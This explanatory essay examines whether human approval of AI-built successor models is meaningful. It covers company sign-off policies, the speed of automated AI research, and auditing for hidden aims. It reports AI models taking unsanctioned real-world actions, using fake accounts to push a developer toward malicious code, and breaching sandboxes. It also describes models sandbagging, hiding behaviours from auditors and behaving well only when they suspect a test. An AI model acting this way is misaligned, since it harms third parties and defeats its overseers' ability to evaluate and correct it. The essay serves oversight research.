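# Human Approval of a Superhuman AI Successor: What It Can Check, What It Confers and When It Is Empty

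## Who approves a new AI model, and what changes when AI builds it

Before a company puts a new large AI model to work, its staff test the model, write up the results and ask for permission to go on. Named people, usually executives advised by a safety committee, grant or refuse it. This arrangement developed when people built the models. The approvers did not check every line of code, but they could ask the engineer who wrote it a question and understand the answer. AI models now do much of that engineering, and the companies plan to hand over more. It is therefore no longer obvious what human approval does once the approvers cannot follow the work.

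A *successor* is a new AI model for which an earlier AI model did much of the design, training or testing. Its *builder* is the company staff and AI systems that produce it and present it for approval. An *approval gate* is a point that the successor may not pass until named people approve. A *reviewer* is one of those people, whether or not they work for the company. An outside expert who publishes an opinion on a model but cannot hold it back is not a reviewer, however much access the company grants.

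### The decisions a gate can govern

A company makes at least four decisions about a new model, and any of them can require approval. The first is whether to start training. No model exists yet to test, so reviewers have only a plan, a budget and a forecast of what the model will be able to do.

After training a model, the company decides whether staff may use it internally, which can mean giving it access to code, credentials and computing clusters. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the voluntary safety framework of the company that makes the Claude models, links the near-term danger of sabotage to this internal use. A model used heavily inside an AI company has the opportunity to interfere with the training of its successors and with the evidence people use to judge their safety.

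Use in research is a special case of internal use, and it is probably the stage that matters most for successors, because the model is then working on its own replacement and can pass its faults to later models. A waiting period, a fixed time during which nobody may use a new model to improve later ones, would delay this step. Public release usually comes last and draws the most attention, but by then a model may already have done a lot of work inside the company.

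### Who signs off now

Anthropic bases approval on a Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months. Staff experts assess the risks and draft the report, and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the company's scaling policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what development or deployment may go ahead. They then inform the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body with a say in who sits on the board.

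The board and the Trust vote on the report in only one case. Anthropic may conclude that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry but still want to proceed, partly because it believes its models add little to the danger other companies already create. If that argument plays a major role, two signatures are not enough, and both bodies must also approve.

Because the Risk Report is published on a schedule rather than for each model, the public sees less of the approvals for internal and research use than of the approval for release. The Responsible Scaling Officer approves relevant development and deployment decisions as they come up. If Anthropic finds that a model already in internal use poses significantly greater risks than any it has analysed in public, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. The next Risk Report then covers how people made the decision and whether it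 still seems reasonable. The decision that matters most to successors is the one to allow internal use, and the public may get an explanation of it only after the model has started work.

Outside organisations review some Risk Reports but have no vote. When a report covers a model past the company's threshold for automated research, and the public version leaves out important information, at least one outside organisation must read a nearly complete version and publish its opinion. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the Trust the power to request such a review and to approve the choice of organisation. The outside organisation has 30 days to comment. For now, Anthropic aims, but does not promise, to have the comments before the board and the Trust look at the report.

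In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's share prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that the founders will largely run Anthropic through a special class of shares, and that together with the employees they can overrule the Trust. The chief executive, who approves the Risk Reports, is one of those founders.

Earlier versions of the policy left less to the judgment of the people who sign, because a fixed rule settled some of what they now decide. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic had originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next capability level. The February 2026 version separated what the company plans to do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow the recommendations if other developers do not. It reasoned that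 if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones may set the pace.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, divides the roles more clearly. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders makes recommendations, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects them, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decisions. The group can recommend deployment, or it can ask for further tests or stronger protections. When OpenAI reorganised the board committee in September 2024, it said the committee could delay a release over safety concerns.

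The framework has two capability thresholds. A model that reaches "High" needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, whether or not anyone intends to release it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European law, extends approval to continued development and internal use where these apply. OpenAI also commits to recording why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions might invalidate that justification.

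A document like this is close to a *safety case*, a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Google DeepMind used the term in the 2025 versions of its Frontier Safety Framework. If a model had reached one of the framework's critical capability levels, a corporate governance body had to find its safety case adequate before general release. At all three companies, people inside the company make the final decision.

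### How much of the building AI already does

These procedures assume that someone inside the company understands the model up for approval. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude was contributing significantly to the development of its own successor (ABC News, *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*, 2026). Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. In its October securities filing, the company reported that Claude made more than 90% of code contributions in September.

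The gap between the two percentages matters for approval because someone who decides what to build and has Claude write the code can still explain the design to a reviewer, but this is harder when Claude has led the work. Anthropic's own models also produced the ratings behind the 26%, so even this measure of delegation depends partly on AI judgment.

If this delegation goes far enough, it becomes *recursive self-improvement*, the use of AI models to build better AI models, which in turn build better ones. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the end point as a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and says that this has not happened and is not inevitable.

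People disagree about how fast the process is moving. The best outside evidence is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks without taking payment. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use.

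Their central measure was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores into one scale. Since October 2025, scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up, but called that guess substantially uncertain.

The factor of two is uncertain. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and adding models from other developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that this lower figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, and messier work may not have sped up as much.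 However, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Readers cannot resolve this themselves because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers go faster.

The number has consequences under Anthropic's own rules. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress shows "dramatic acceleration" for reasons that likely relate to automation. The second condition requires Anthropic to observe or expect capabilities improving at twice the rate it would see without significant help from AI, and twice the fastest sustained rate it has seen without that help. Because progress compounds, doubling the rate means fitting two normal years of progress into one.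 If computing power for training triples and algorithms become three times as efficient in a normal year, the combined gain is 3 × 3 = 9 times, and two such years in one would give 9 × 9 = 81 times. Doubling researchers' productivity might not achieve this, because twice the input may not yield twice the progress.

On 2 November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On 9 November, it wrote that it did not think its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had crossed the threshold, though with some uncertainty. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) documents that on 10 November the company amended its investor filing to say it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed in current models. The last two statements are compatible because one concerns a single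 model and the other a trend.

Outside readers had already begun to disagree about the date. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, read the published evidence as showing that Anthropic had crossed it by November (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026).

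On 2 November, Anthropic added to the filing an admission that it had in the past failed to notice a significant acceleration until after the fact. This is awkward for reviewers, because approval requirements that are supposed to tighten at a certain speed are of limited use if nobody can measure that speed in time.

### What reviewers can still follow

In the same 2 November amendment, Anthropic told investors that it did not expect to be able to use Claude safely to design and build successive generations of models on its own without "meaningful human supervision or understanding". Hunt (2026), who quotes this wording in *Anthropic Flags RSI Threshold Nearing in S-1A*, takes it to mean that human oversight stays necessary for as long as the company can enforce it. Anthropic made a statement about safety but did not promise not to proceed. Zinner quotes a companion warning about parts of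 the company's work that "may become difficult for any individual or group of humans to understand and control".

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made a similar observation in a September 2026 blog post: "As the systems become more capable, the results become harder to interpret." Piper (2026) quotes him in *Losing control of AI is actually the plan*, which also imagines a research manager's working day once recursive self-improvement is under way. Hundreds of thousands of AI agents do the research. The manager reads an AI-generated report on the next generation of models, and another arrives before the first is finished. According to the summary, which was written by an AI that the manager does not quite trust, two years of work takes two weeks.

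Piper, a journalist, is arguing for regulation, and her picture is a projection. A company where Claude leads about a quarter of the research has not reached that point. But the mechanism she identifies does not depend on the extreme case. Research speeds up each time a company authorises a new model for internal use, so reviewers who approve a model add to their own future workload. More reviewers would help with that workload, but they would do much less about Pachocki's difficulty, which is that the results themselves are hard to interpret.

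Reviewers who cannot understand how a model was developed can still test how it behaves. However, a model with *evaluation awareness* recognises that it is, or may be, under test, and may behave well only for that reason. The lowest tier of OpenAI's scale for loss-of-control risk already includes models that can, if prompted, tell that they are being evaluated. The next tier includes models that can plant software flaws that expert reviewers miss.

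The other recourse is *scalable oversight*, meaning methods that help people, often with AI assistance, to judge work they could not judge alone. For example, Anthropic plans to log all critical development activity and have AI search the logs for signs of trouble. When AI assists in this way, people must also judge whether they can trust it. Anthropic warns that AI systems may come to do much of the research behind risk assessments, and that analysts must then consider whether those systems have manipulated key evidence.

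A person may, however, have the power to stop a project without being able to understand it. There are five accounts of what approval achieves in that case. The first is that it checks the things about a successor that people can still judge. The second is that requiring a signature forces the builder to set out an explicit safety argument, which others can then attack. The third is that the requirement may be worth having simply because it slows the pace at which one model follows another. The fourth is that approval is a source of legitimacy and accountability, because it gives those subject to the decision reason to accept it as rightfully made and leaves an identifiable person who must explain it and bear the consequences. The fifth is that approval does none of this and only makes a settled decision look considered.

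## What it means for an approval to be ceremonial

An approval is *ceremonial* only if it has no effect on which successors pass, how the builder prepares them, when they pass or who has to answer for them. The comparison is with what would have happened if the builder had gone ahead without asking anyone. People tend to call an approval a rubber stamp when the approver never says no, but that is a poor test because reviewers can have good reasons to approve every successor.

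The comparison has to cover the whole approval process, including what the builder does because it expects a review. Even if approving a faultless successor changes nothing, the same reviewers might have stopped a faulty one.

Data protection regulators have faced a version of this problem for years. European law restricts decisions about people "based solely" on automated processing, and a company could try to avoid this by having an employee sign each decision. AEPD's *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, a guide from the Spanish regulator, quotes the EU's position that the decision still counts as fully automated if the employee routinely applies the machine's output "without any actual influence on the result". The critical question in ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, the British regulator's guidance, is whether a person can really influence a decision before it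 takes effect.

These tests cover only an approval's effect on which successors pass. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which grew out of a research seminar on human oversight, instead considers oversight effective if it makes harms rarer and less severe. A gate that delays every successor by a month but prevents no harm is ineffective by that standard. It is not ceremonial, though, because it causes a real delay, which someone who wants slower AI development may value.

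Calling an approval ceremonial is therefore a strong accusation, but an approval that has an effect, and so isn't ceremonial, can still be bad. Wagner's *Liable, but Not in Control?* uses the term "quasi-automation" for systems that include people as little more than rubber stamps. If such a person takes the blame for a decision that others controlled, the approval has changed who is held responsible, which may be worse than having no effect.

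*Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (Zheng, Pan and Lan, 2026) treats human approval as substantive only when the person can inspect the evidence and the objections to it, ask for further checks, and genuinely override or escalate a recommendation. Otherwise approval "risks becoming ceremonial". These are sensible conditions for an approval to influence which successors pass. But a reviewer who has all of these powers may never use them, and a reviewer with none may still delay a release by a week. Whether a reviewer has the powers is therefore evidence about whether an approval has an effect, but it doesn't settle the question.

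### When approval carries information

An approval is evidence about a successor's safety only if safe and unsafe successors have different chances of being approved. If their chances are the same, learning that a successor was approved gives no reason to think it safer than before, whether reviewers approve nearly everything or hardly anything.

Suppose one successor in 100 is unsafe. At Gate A, reviewers approve 99% of the safe successors and 30% of the unsafe ones. At Gate B, they approve 98.3% of successors, whether safe or unsafe. The results for 10,000 successors at each gate are as follows.

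| | Gate A | Gate B |
|---|---|---|
| Safe successors approved, out of 9,900 | 9,801 | about 9,732 |
| Unsafe successors approved, out of 100 | 30 | about 98 |
| Approval rate overall | 98.3% | 98.3% |
| Chance that an approved successor is unsafe | 0.3% | 1% |
| Chance that a refused successor is unsafe | 41% | 1% |

An outsider who saw only the overall approval rates could not tell the gates apart, even though approval at Gate A cuts the chance that a successor is unsafe by more than two thirds and approval at Gate B does not change it. The odds that an approved successor is unsafe are the odds before approval multiplied by the approval rate for unsafe successors divided by the rate for safe ones. At Gate A the odds start at 1 to 99 and the ratio is 0.30/0.99, so approval lowers the odds to about 1 to 327. At Gate B the ratio is 1, so the odds stay the same.

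Doctors have the same problem with diagnostic tests. *From blue November to broader diagnosis* (Silveira, Rocha and colleagues, 2025) recommends the Youden index, which is the share of sick patients the test detects plus the share of healthy patients it clears, minus 1. For a gate, the index is the share of unsafe successors that reviewers refuse plus the share of safe ones they approve, minus 1. Gate A scores 0.70 + 0.99 − 1 = 0.69, and Gate B scores 0.017 + 0.983 − 1 = 0.

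A score can also fall below zero, and *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values* calls a test with such a score misleading. At a gate, a negative score would mean that unsafe successors pass more often than safe ones. This could happen if reviewers rely on behavioural tests and only the unsafe successors can tell when they are being tested.

The index does not depend on how common unsafe successors are, but the probability that a decision is correct does. In an example from Silveira and colleagues, an HIV test detects 99.7% of infections and clears 98.5% of uninfected people, but in a population where 0.24% of people have the virus, only 13.7% of positive results are correct. Similarly, 99 of the 169 successors that reviewers refuse at Gate A are safe. People at the company might notice that most refusals were unnecessary and conclude that the reviewers are useless, even though the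 reviewers catch 70% of unsafe successors. If one successor in five were unsafe, the gate's index would be the same, but 7% of the successors it approved would be unsafe.

Real reviewers can differ this much depending on what they see. In an experiment in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), people decided whether to let AI agents carry out requests. With a conventional prompt, they approved 91.7% of legitimate requests and 55.0% of unsafe ones. With the fullest display, which set out the consequences of a request, they approved 85.8% and 24.2%, raising the Youden index from 0.37 to 0.62. If one request in 100 were unsafe, the chance that an approved request was unsafe would be 0.6% with the conventional prompt and 0.28% with the fullest display.

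Most of the drop in unsafe approvals came from giving people more information. Arranging the same facts around consequences, instead of in a chronological log, lowered unsafe approvals by an estimated 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval ran from a drop of 19.7 points to a rise of 3.8. Since more information changed what people approved, even the participants who let through more than half of the unsafe requests were not giving ceremonial approval. But they were judging requests that a person can understand once the facts are on the screen, and people may not be able to understand a successor even then. Half of the requests in the experiment were also unsafe, and people may pay less attention when danger is rare.

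At a real gate, nobody knows beforehand which successors are unsafe, so measuring the two approval rates requires other methods, such as submitting a model with a planted defect.

### The right to decide and control over the decision

Reviewers who care about the outcome may still approve things they do not understand. The standard explanation, from economics, is the distinction Aghion and Tirole (1997) draw in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, effective control over decisions. Shareholders have formal authority over a board but limited control of it. Top executives may dominate the board, but they often rubber-stamp their divisions' projects.

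Their model has a principal, for example a chief executive, and an agent, for example a division manager. The agent looks for a project and proposes one. The projects all look alike until someone investigates, and at least one is so bad that neither person would choose blindly. If the principal keeps the right to decide, her expected payoff is

u_P = E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g_P(E)

Here u_P is the principal's payoff, and B is the profit from the project she would choose if she knew what each project was worth. E is the probability that she learns this, and g_P(E) measures the time and effort she needs to reach that probability. The agent learns it with probability e. The fraction of B that she can expect from the project he likes best is α, which measures how closely his interests agree with hers. Aghion and Tirole assume that α is greater than 0 and at most 1.

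With probability E, the principal is informed, picks her preferred project and earns B. If she is uninformed and the agent is informed, she approves his proposal and expects to earn αB. If neither is informed, no project goes ahead and there is no profit.

Suppose B is 100, E is 0.2, e is 0.9 and α is 0.8. On average, the principal gains 0.2 × 100 = 20 from her own knowledge and 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 100 = 57.6 from approving proposals she could not check. If she refused everything she did not understand, she would lose almost three quarters of her expected gain. She therefore does best to approve, and the agent has real authority in 72% of cases, although she could overrule him at any time.

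The model also predicts how hard she will try to understand. She investigates until the benefit of a little more effort no longer outweighs the burden, and that benefit is proportional to (1 − αe)B. This quantity is 28 with the numbers above, and falls to about 10 if α and e both rise to 0.95. Reviewers may therefore check less as builders become more capable and more trusted, even if no reviewer is lazy. Athey, Bryan and Gans, in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, find that an organisation that wants its people to keep learning about their choices has some reason to let them decide, and even to invest less in making its AI reliable.

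Time pressure has a similar effect. In a version of the model where the principal investigates only after receiving a proposal, and the product becomes obsolete on a fixed date, she investigates less thoroughly when the product's life is shorter. Aghion and Tirole also observe that outside members of a thesis jury usually have to accept the thesis if they get involved only once it is finished. Reviewers who first hear of a successor after it has been trained are in much the same position.

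*Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies the distinction to AI. A system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority while managers keep the formal sign-off. At an AI company, this could happen well before anyone signs the approval, when AI systems choose which tests to run and draft the report on the results.

### When alignment is the thing under review

The case for approving what one does not understand depends on α, the extent to which the proposer's aims agree with the approver's. A chief executive can judge a manager's α from the manager's career, pay and colleagues. When the proposal is a successor, the reviewers' main job is to find out whether its aims agree with theirs, and the same doubt may also apply to the AI systems that helped to build it. Reviewers who approve because they trust the builder are therefore assuming the agreement they were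 supposed to check.

The reviewers also cannot assume that α is positive. Suppose a safe successor brings a gain of B, an unsafe one causes a loss of L, and the successor is unsafe with probability p. The expected value of approving blindly is then (1 − p)B − pL. If p is 1%, this is positive only if the loss is less than 99 times the gain. Approval at Gate B does not change that limit, but approval at Gate A raises it to about 327 times. Anyone who thinks the loss could be thousands of times the gain would have to refuse at both gates without further evidence. If p were one in 10,000, the limit for blind approval would be 9,999 times. The decision therefore depends heavily on p, which the reviewers do not know and cannot learn by trusting the builder.

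Aghion and Tirole considered a milder form of the problem in a footnote. If one of the plausible projects would lose money for the principal, she can refuse to approve anything until the agent shows that his proposal is not the bad one. Her formal authority is then worth something even though she doesn't know which project is bad. This works only if the agent's evidence is what economists call hard, meaning that she can verify it herself. If his information is soft, meaning that she cannot check it, his proposal is only a suggestion.

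Evidence about a successor can be hard in one respect and soft in another. Reviewers may be able to confirm a safety test score by rerunning the test, but because of evaluation awareness, the score is only soft evidence of how the model will behave in deployment. A good record for earlier models has a similar weakness. It is evidence about α if the new model resembles the earlier ones, but a successor is often worth building because it differs from them.

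None of this is a reason to give up the right to decide. Aghion and Tirole mention that a principal has reason to keep formal authority when α is very negative, because an agent with the right to decide could impose very bad choices on her. The possibility that a builder or successor is badly misaligned therefore makes the approval step more valuable, but it also removes the usual excuse for approving on trust.

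### Deference, rare refusal and honest error

Deferring to someone who knows more is often sensible. A reviewer with no training in security may approve a successor because the security team recommends it, and would refuse if the team advised against it. The reviewer adds no knowledge, but the approval still carries information because the team's objections can stop a successor. It would not carry that information if the reviewer deferred to the builder regardless of what anyone found. Deference is rational only if it rests on a reason for trust that could fail, and the reviewer would stop deferring if it did.

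The philosopher Philip Pettit calls this kind of influence virtual control. Hindriks (2021), in *Rules, Equilibria and Virtual Control*, explains it with two of Pettit's analogies. In the first, a ball rolls in a straight line between posts that do not push it but would keep it on course if it strayed. In the second, a heating system switches on only when the room's temperature differs substantially from the target.

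An approval is also ceremonial if a dangerous successor would look exactly like a safe one to the reviewer. The reviewer may sincerely intend to refuse any successor that looks dangerous, but this intention never affects which successors pass. In that respect the approval is as empty as one from a reviewer who never reads the file. Good faith does not prevent this, though most people who worry about rubber stamps are worrying about bad faith.

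Hindriks doubts that Pettit's standby causes are inactive until needed. Pettit describes a golfer who thinks about self-interest only when the club raises its fees, but people often compare fees before they join, so self-interest probably influenced the golfer from the start. A veto that reviewers rarely use may likewise influence a builder all along, because a builder that expects a refusal can fix the successor first or not submit it.

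*The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy* (Weingast and Moran, 1982) made this argument about the US Congress and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law. Critics saw rare and superficial hearings as proof that Congress had lost control of its agencies. Weingast and Moran replied that rare hearings are just as consistent with Congress being in control, since the more effective a "club behind the door" is, the less often Congress has to use it.

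To decide between the theories, they compared the cases the commission chose from 1964 to 1976 with the views of the senators on the subcommittee that oversaw it, as measured by a liberal lobby group's ratings. When the ratings were higher, the commission brought a larger share of its cases under a consumer credit law that consumer activists favoured. Almost the whole subcommittee changed in 1977, and its average rating fell from 57 to 26 in two years. The public hearings and sanctions followed in 1979, while cases begun under the old members were still in progress.

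This is decent evidence that the overseers mattered, although a shift in public opinion could have influenced both the senators and the commission. It also suggests that one way to test a gate with few refusals is to check whether the builder's conduct changes when the reviewers change. But the threat of a veto works only on faults the builder knows about. If an AI system has introduced a defect that nobody at the company has noticed, the company won't hold the successor back for fear of refusal.

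Reviewers may also let something pass on purpose. Aghion and Tirole describe a superior who builds a reputation for overruling subordinates only on important matters, so that subordinates keep showing initiative on others. Aghion and Tirole distinguish this from rubber-stamping because the superior knows enough to overrule but chooses not to.

Honest errors are easier to tell from ceremonial approvals in theory than in the public eye. Reviewers at Gate A approve 30 of every 100 unsafe successors. If one of those causes an accident, its approval will look like a rubber stamp, even though Gate A stops most unsafe successors. Luck can also make a ceremonial gate look effective. At Gate B, 99 of every 100 approved successors are safe, so the reviewers may look wise for years.

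### Two difficult cases

An approval is not ceremonial if it changes how the builder prepares successors, even if the reviewer never refuses one. Suppose a reviewer will approve every successor, safe or unsafe, but asks good questions first. The approval itself carries no information about whether a successor is safe. But if the builder finds and repairs half of the unsafe successors while answering the questions, the chance that a successor is unsafe falls from 1% to 0.5% before the reviewer signs. Counting refusals would not measure this effect.

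The reviewer's questions have a real effect if they lead the builder to retrain the model or run a test it had skipped. If the builder only rewrites the report so that the reviewer will have fewer questions next time, the successor is unchanged and the approval may be ceremonial after all. The arrangement is also fragile, because once the builder's staff realise that approval is certain, they will answer carefully only if they want to know the answers themselves.

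Suppose reviewers veto successors at random, as they do at a low rate at Gate B. Their vetoes stop some successors that would otherwise have passed, but safe and unsafe ones fail equally often, so approval is no evidence of safety. The gate also gives the builder no reason to make its successors safer, because safer successors would be no more likely to pass.

A random veto can still delay successors. If the builder may resubmit a refused successor after a month, Gate B delays successors by about half a day on average. If reviewers tossed a coin for each submission, the average delay would be a month. That gate would slow development considerably, so it would not be ceremonial. It would also be dangerous if anyone outside mistook its approvals for judgments about safety.

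Inspecting successors at random differs from refusing them at random. Suppose reviewers examine a random one in ten successors as carefully as at Gate A and approve the others without examining them. They would refuse 7% of unsafe successors and 0.1% of safe ones, and the chance that an approved successor is unsafe would fall only from 1% to 0.93%. But the builder could not know in advance which successors they would examine, so it would have some reason to prepare every successor as though it would be examined.

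## Judging a successor by its values and behaviour

A reviewer who approves a successor on trust assumes that its aims agree with the reviewer's own. But perhaps reviewers can check those aims directly, without checking the engineering. Most patients could not follow a hip operation, yet they can tell whether the surgeon means well and whether they can walk afterwards. People might judge a successor the same way, even if AI systems had done all the work of building it.

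The argument has three premises:

1. What matters about a successor is what it aims at and what it brings about.
2. People can judge aims and outcomes without following the means.
3. What reviewers see during the review predicts what the successor will do afterwards.

The claim about prediction is currently the most doubtful, because models increasingly recognise when people are testing them. The comparison with surgery also leaves out other surgeons, who can follow the operation and have a say in who may operate.

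### Whether only aims and outcomes matter

People also care how a successor gets its results. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately left internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes how the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code.

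Someone who scored only whether the model found the data would have missed this. A defender of the argument can reply that harm to the developer also counts as an outcome. That is fair, but reviewers then have to find out what a successor does along the way. If it does months of research, they could end up doing much of the work they had hoped to skip.

A model's aims are also hard to determine. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the hacking exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in other companies' models. A reviewer who interviewed such a model about its values would hear the right answers but learn little about what it would do.

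Good aims don't guarantee good outcomes either. Anthropic called an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, its best-aligned model to date by a significant margin, but also thought it likely posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any model it had released. *Section 4a*, a summary of that model's safety documentation, explains that a more capable model can do more harm on the rare occasions when it acts badly. A well-meaning successor can also make a mistake while working on the next model, and examining its values wouldn't reveal the mistake.

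### A plan that takes ten years

Suppose reviewers ask a successor to plan the water supply of a dry city. It proposes to pump treated river water underground in wet years and draw it up again in droughts. Within months, people can judge the price, the taste of the water and the state of the roads dug up for the work. They can also tell, without knowing any chemistry, that having a reserve that outlasts any drought in ten years' time would be better than having wells ruined by arsenic that the treated water slowly dissolved out of the rock. But they need chemistry to predict which will happen, unless they are willing to wait the ten years.

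People can usually recognise a good outcome when they see one, but they can predict an outcome only if they understand what produces it or trust someone else's forecast. The premise that people can judge outcomes without understanding the means therefore conflates recognising an outcome with predicting it.

This matters less when reviewers can see the outcome before they decide, or when people can undo it afterwards. For example, reviewers could let the city start pumping, watch the water and stop if it gets worse. The hard cases are those where the outcome is slow and irreversible. Early signs would help, such as traces of arsenic in a test well in the second year, but someone has to know which signs to look for and where to drill. If the successor chooses the signs, the reviewers are still relying on its understanding, which they were trying to avoid.

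Ten years is also a long time in AI development. If a new model appeared every six months and helped build the next, twenty generations would pass before anyone knew whether the water plan had worked.

The reviewers would have the successor's explanation of why the plan is safe, and it would probably be a good one. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on how people handle such explanations. In its basic experiment, students answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, which were hard enough that a separate group had got only 47% right. The students then discussed five of the questions with a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, the model argued for the right answer every time, half the time or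 never, depending on the student's group. The fifth conversation measured how far students still relied on it.

When the students learned the correct answer after each conversation, they adjusted their reliance on the models well. Models that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, and models that had always been wrong persuaded them 21%. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so a perfect record gave a model no advantage. Reliance started high and fell only when students saw evidence of errors. Arguing for the truth gave a model an advantage only when students were already confident in their own answer.

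These students had a few minutes for each puzzle, and professional reviewers with weeks to work should do better. However, the puzzles had short answers that anyone could look up afterwards. The water plan will have no such answer for a decade, so its reviewers are in the same position as the students who got no feedback.

They may even be worse off, because they do get feedback on other things. Jones and colleagues found that a good record increased people's trust in a language model more than it increased their trust in another person. If a successor had been right about a hundred questions with quick answers, people would therefore be likely to trust its answer to the ten-year question, although being good at the first kind of question is weak evidence of being good at the second.

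### How testers look for bad aims

Reviewers who cannot judge the plan can still examine the successor that made it. They would have some reassurance if the successor aimed to give the city clean water and was honest about its doubts. Companies look for bad aims before release mainly by tempting the model to misbehave, auditing it for hidden behaviour, and inspecting its internal activity.

A tempting scenario gives the model a task along with an easy way to cheat or break the rules. For example, Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, that it had deliberately weakened. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5.

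Temptation works best when testers can guess a bad model's aims. If they can't, they have to audit the model. Researchers test how good auditors are with auditing games, in which one group plants a hidden behaviour in a model and another tries to find it. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran such a game in 2025. That December, UK AISI used the format to compare ten ways of detecting sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability.

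Earlier work had produced only a handful of models to practise auditing on. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56. Each was a copy of Llama 3.3 70B, a model anyone can download, trained to have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or keeping a secret loyalty to a country. Half learned the behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. The researchers then trained them all, in one of two ways, not to confess.

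The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It chatted with each target, sometimes using an extra tool, and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues counted an audit as a success if any of the ten was right.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It had a second AI model write many varied texts for the target to continue outside the usual chat format, where the target was more likely to reveal something. Tools that read or altered the target's internal activity helped less. On the models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, they raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. A tool meant to make targets more honest lowered the overall success rate to 22.3%.

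Audit success depended heavily on how a model had acquired its behaviour. The best tool succeeded in 86.6% of audits of models in that same easier group, but its advantage largely disappeared on models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confession. This is a problem for anyone reviewing a successor, because nobody knows in advance how a hidden aim would have got into it.

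Even with the best tool, the agent failed in 42% of audits, although it knew there was something to find and had ten guesses. A company's own team, with a stronger model and more time, should do better. But a gate's value also depends on how often an auditor would accuse a harmless model, which the benchmark can't measure because every model in it was hiding something.

Sheshadri and colleagues also noticed that good tools did not always produce good audits. The agent sometimes ignored a tool, could not separate its useful output from noise, or had the evidence but failed to work out what it meant. Human reviewers with many test results to read could easily fail in the same ways.

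Inspecting a model's internal activity has revealed some things that its behaviour alone would not. When Mythos 5 took reckless or destructive actions to complete a user's task, Anthropic found internal signs that the model was aware it was breaking the rules. It also found that the model was sometimes aware of being tested without saying so. A reviewer who looked for this awareness only in the model's written reasoning would therefore miss some cases.

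### When the model suspects a test

A scenario that tempts a model to misbehave is informative only if the model treats it as it would a real situation. According to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Pogorelec reports that in Anthropic's own tests, the model voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models. Anthropic said this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

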